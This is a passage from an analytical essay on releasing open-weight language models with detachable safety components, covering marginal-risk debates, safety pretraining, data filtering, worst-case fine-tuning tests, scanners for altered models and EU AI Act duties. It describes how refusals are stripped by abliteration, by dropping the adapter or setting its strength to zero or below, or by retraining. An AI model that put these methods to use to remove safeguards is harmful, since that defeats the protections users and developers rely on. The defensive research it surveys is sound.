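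The condition about models already available supports a low estimate of the added risk, since a new release adds little if people can already get something equivalent. But NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one. It also saw a problem with waiting for proof, because the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had released the dangerous model.

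In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe the marginal-risk approach as complex in practice. They judge that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. They also warn that small increases in risk can compound. If each of ten releases raised total risk by 3%, none would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 34%. The same could happen with detachable components if each developer justified a release by pointing to components others had already published.

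Tse and colleagues report that the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, expresses the same urgency about misuse of open models as the 2026 report. Both documents also support preserving the benefits of openness. They cite the Consensus for the point that a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release.

These judgements are about open weights in general. They are good reasons to estimate the risk before a release, but they don't show whether a separate safety component increases that risk.

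### Where the added risk is likely to be largest

On this evidence, detachability probably adds little to the risk of a small, popular chat model whose starting version is already public. It could add more in other cases, and a developer can identify many of them before release:

| Feature of the release | Smaller added risk | Larger added risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Already public | Not otherwise published |
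| Behaviour without the component | Keeps many of its refusals | Follows instructions and rarely refuses |
| Altered models of equal ability | Easy to find and run | Rare or hard to run |
| Contents of the component | Safety tuning mixed with other skills | Safety tuning alone |
| Popular software | Loads the component by default | Leaves it out |

How much each of these features matters depends on the model's abilities. Even a large increase in the number of people who remove the safety tuning adds little risk if the model can't help anyone do serious harm, but a small increase could be unacceptable if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

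A better estimate would need a direct comparison between open models that come with separate safety components and similar models with merged tuning. For each model, researchers could record how soon the first altered copy appeared, how well it worked and how many people downloaded it. They could also check how often repackaged copies left the separate component out. This would measure the effect on access. Estimating harm would also require incident reports that identify the model involved, and Casper and colleagues note that the use and effects of open models are hard to track.

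## Choosing a release that does not depend on the detachable part

An open release with a separate safety component is only as safe as the model without that component. A developer can make that model safer by teaching it about harm during pre-training or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. People who download models can also check them and sometimes repair an adapter that lacks refusals.

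### Four ways to package a model

| What the developer publishes | What a user gets at zero strength | What it takes to change the safety tuning | What protection remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tuned model alone | The download has no such setting | Retraining, or one command if an automated program supports the model | Any refusals that survive the change |
| The starting and tuned models | The starting model, which often only continues text | Opening the other file; subtracting one model from the other gives all other strengths | The starting model may be a poor assistant |
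| The starting model and a separate safety component | The starting model, which may be a good assistant | Leaving out a file or changing a number | Any safety tuning already in the starting model |
| A tuned model whose training data left out dangerous knowledge | The download has no such setting | The same as for the tuned model alone, but restoring the knowledge takes specialist text | The model still lacks the knowledge, in the filtered subjects only |

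The separate component takes the least skill to remove, and the protection that remains can be as weak as Zephyr-7B's or as strong as Llama 3 8B Instruct's. A developer could add a filter to any of the packages, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable a filter that runs on their own computers, so it would mainly help people who want it.

A developer can also combine a separate component with filtered training data. A user who leaves out the component then gets a model that may refuse very little but knows less about dangerous topics such as some areas of biology. If filtering works, this is probably the best option for a developer who wants to offer both open weights and an adjustable setting.

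### Teaching a model about harm during pre-training

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested which pre-training methods produce refusals that last. They compared six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, taken from *Safety Pretraining* (2025). The versions differ in what they learned about harm. Some were trained on unsafe web text that a language model had rewritten as lessons or warnings, such as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is troubling. Some were also trained on sample refusals, labels marking harmful text, or both.

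The researchers then suppressed the internal activity most closely linked to refusal in each model, without retraining the model. They sent each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the change, and ChatGPT-5 judged which replies were refusals.

| What the model learned from | Effect of the change on refusals of harmful prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | Refusals fell |
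| Only text that a classifier rated safe | Refusals fell |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | Refusals fell for many prompts |
| The same text with labels | Refusals fell slightly |
| The same text with sample refusals | Refusals held up better than without the samples |
| The same text with labels and sample refusals | Refusals fell least |

Before the change, the version trained on safe and rewritten text, without labels or sample refusals, refused more harmful prompts than any other version. A developer who tested only the unmodified models would therefore have chosen one of the more fragile ones.

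Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety training lasts longer when it combines several signals, and that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralise. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second, because none of the six recipes relied on sample refusals alone. The experiment also used only 50 harmful prompts, so a single reply moves the refusal rate by two percentage points. The researchers counted refusals but did not check whether the other replies would have helped anyone do harm. Qwen3, which did not have this pre-training, lost no refusals. Its refusals may be robust, or the method may have missed its target in that model.

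A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) retrained filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

Agnihotri and colleagues also asked models to judge whether replies were refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that answered the request. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a model to report that its safety component is missing.

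The drawbacks of such pre-training may be modest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents to an ordinary training mix, which needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general abilities. But only a developer who does the pre-training can use these methods. Someone who builds an adapter for another company's model has to look for one that already has this training.

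### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models they first removed text related to these threats from the training data.

Their filter keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of 6,178. The strict version discards all other documents. A milder version, which they used in the last part of training, sends those documents to a classifier that selects which to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

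The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.2% right and the filtered ones 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm other abilities.

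More importantly, the filtered models resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times the retraining that the best post-training safeguards had withstood. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have undone, within several hundred steps, even safeguards designed to resist tampering. Retraining the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the missing knowledge back either, which matters to people who adapt models for innocent purposes.

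The barrier is not very high in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the real obstacle is good training text, since the dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But they don't know how much expertise someone would need to assemble a truly dangerous dataset.

Instead of retraining the model, a user can give it a document that contains the answer. The filtered models used these documents about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, reduced this problem, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained the circuit breakers as LoRA adapters, so a developer who published them as separate files would make that protection detachable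 too.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents could be an advantage when the model is hosted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect the model to a specialist database only for trusted users. The provider would then control access to the knowledge itself instead of weakening refusals.

Filtering has other limits:

- It seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. A model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without precise knowledge that a filter could remove.
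- It can discard useful text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, 56% of the documents flagged by the word list were harmless.
- It may not suit every subject. Casper and colleagues cite mixed results for narrow scientific topics, and call it an open question whether filtering can separate attacking computer systems from defending them.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and had no chat training, so the results may differ for a large assistant.

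Removing only some of the text may achieve little. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large collection.

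### Testing the worst version before release

The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions simply because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues therefore estimated how capable an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build an equally capable model from scratch.

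Wallace and colleagues made private copies of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained some of them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from other companies. Overall, the copies scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the copies scored slightly higher than the other open-weight models on some tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

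They did not give the competing open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do at worst. They also acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. The conclusion applies only to that model in August 2025, so a developer releasing a stronger model needs to repeat the work.

Few developers report doing so. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with tests of altered versions. None mentioned training to resist tampering, or releasing the model in stages. (Developers may have done more than they reported.)

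For a model with a detachable component, this testing can start with the component's strength set to 0 and to negative values, which requires no retraining. If the starting model is too dangerous to publish alone, I think adding a separate safety component does not make it acceptable to publish. The developer should move the necessary protection into the starting model or keep the model hosted. A limited trial through a hosted service can also reveal problems while the developer can still withdraw the model.

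### Checking a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model from a third party may not know whether anyone has altered its safety tuning. If the original developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, the user can check that the download matches the original exactly. But the hash also changes when someone compresses the model to run on an ordinary computer, so it can't distinguish a harmless conversion from a dangerous change.

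*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that examines a model's activations. It runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through the model, such as a question about building a bomb and one about building a birdhouse. It then measures the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the variation within each group. A score above 3.5 passes, and a score below 2 suggests that safety training is missing. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, and compressing one Llama model lowered its score only from 5.67 to 5.42.

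Messenger tested 14 configurations from four model families, and also sent each one 20 harmful prompts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Separation score | Compliance with harmful prompts | Scanner's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 57% | Pass |
| Altered copy, refusal direction removed | 3.33 | 93% | Warning |
| Altered copy, retrained | 5.45 | 97% | Pass |
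| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 5% | Pass |
| Altered copy of that Gemma model | 4.54 | 100% | Pass |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 1.39 | 95% | Critical |

Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models and tested them on the fourteenth, repeating this for each model. The scanner classified ten of the 14 correctly (71%). Two of the four errors are debatable. Flagging Mistral's model counted as an error because it is an official release, but the model complied with nearly everything, so the warning was useful. The scanner also rated the altered Llama copy in the second row as worse than its label, and the model's behaviour justified that rating. The other two errors, on the retrained Llama copy and the altered Gemma, are real misses.

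Another check compares the model's activations with those of a trusted original. Messenger reports that it catches the altered Gemma, but the figures make this doubtful. At the layer where the scanner normally measures Gemma, the similarity was 0.83, above the scanner's minimum of 0.8, and the separation had changed by about 15%, below its limit of 20%. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 at other layers. Neither check detects the retrained Llama copy.

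The scores are also imprecise. Across all models and the three safety concepts that the scanner measures, 62% of the confidence intervals included the pass mark. Messenger recommends the scanner for a quick first look, followed by behavioural tests. Sending the 20 harmful prompts took two or three minutes per model and exposed both misses, so a user checking one model might as well start with the prompts. The scanner makes more sense for a site that has to check thousands of models.

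### Restoring refusals to a shared adapter

An adapter can lack refusals even if nobody intended harm. People share LoRA adapters that specialise a model in medicine, law or finance, and the makers may not have trained them on any safety examples. The person who downloads one usually has neither the original training data nor a set of safety examples to repair it with.

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) propose a repair method called NeWTral. They trained pairs of adapters on the same specialist data, adding safety examples for only one adapter in each pair. They then trained neural networks to convert the unsafe adapter's weights into weights close to those of the safe one. The user passes a downloaded adapter through NeWTral once, without any further training.

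NeWTral blends the outputs of two such networks. One makes small changes that preserve specialist knowledge but may leave too many harmful answers. The other makes large changes that push adapters for different subjects towards nearly the same weights and lose much of their expertise. A third network sets the proportions of the blend for each weight matrix.

On seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, NeWTral reduced the average success rate of harmful prompts from about 70% to 13%. It kept about 88% of the adapters' knowledge, measured mainly by how closely the answers resembled the originals. Including safety examples in the training data from the start worked better in one comparison, with a success rate of 2% against about 10% for NeWTral, so it is the better option for anyone who still has that data.

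The results were weaker on adapters that other people had made. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from a public hub and tested them on 1,000 harmful prompts in total. Across all 14, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, and the other two got worse by 4 and 6 percentage points. After the repair, 207 replies went from harmful to safe, but 61 went from safe to harmful. The user therefore needs to test an adapter before and after the repair, and keep the original in case the repair makes it worse.

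Five of the 14 adapters were designed to remove refusals from chat models. Arazzi and colleagues tested them on models that had only been pre-trained, so the results don't show whether NeWTral would repair them on chat models. Each base model needs its own version of NeWTral. The method also fails when a publisher designs an adapter to defeat it. One such adapter answered 85% of harmful questions after the repair, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the countermeasure.

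The work also casts doubt on using one safety vector for every adapter. The change that made an adapter safe in one subject was almost unrelated to the change needed in another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, so a developer who offers a reusable safety component should test it on adapters from several subjects.

### When changing a model brings legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on these duties. The guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume such an effect when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

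The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who doesn't know how much computation that was, and can't estimate it, should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. Changing a strength setting needs no training, so on a literal reading, moving α from 1 to 0, or even to −1, would never make someone a provider.

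The legal commentary is less certain. *General-purpose AI models* (CMS) calls the threshold a rule of thumb and treats significant change as the core test. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the assessment is case by case. A regulator could therefore argue that reversing a safety component significantly changes a model's systemic risk, even though it takes no training. That argument would be much harder to make about a small change in tone.

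The amount of computation used to change a model is a poor measure of how much the change affects safety. Even the long retraining in *Deep Ignorance* processed only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, roughly 1/600 of the one-third threshold. Most ways of weakening refusals need far less computation than that.

The threshold applies only to downstream modifiers. Orrick explains that later development by the original provider remains part of the same model, so if a provider lowers its own default strength, its existing duties presumably cover the change. A company that ships someone else's model at a lower strength probably doesn't become a provider through that change alone, but the guidelines don't settle the matter. The company should get legal advice before release and keep its test results for both settings, because they are the best evidence of whether the change was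 significant.
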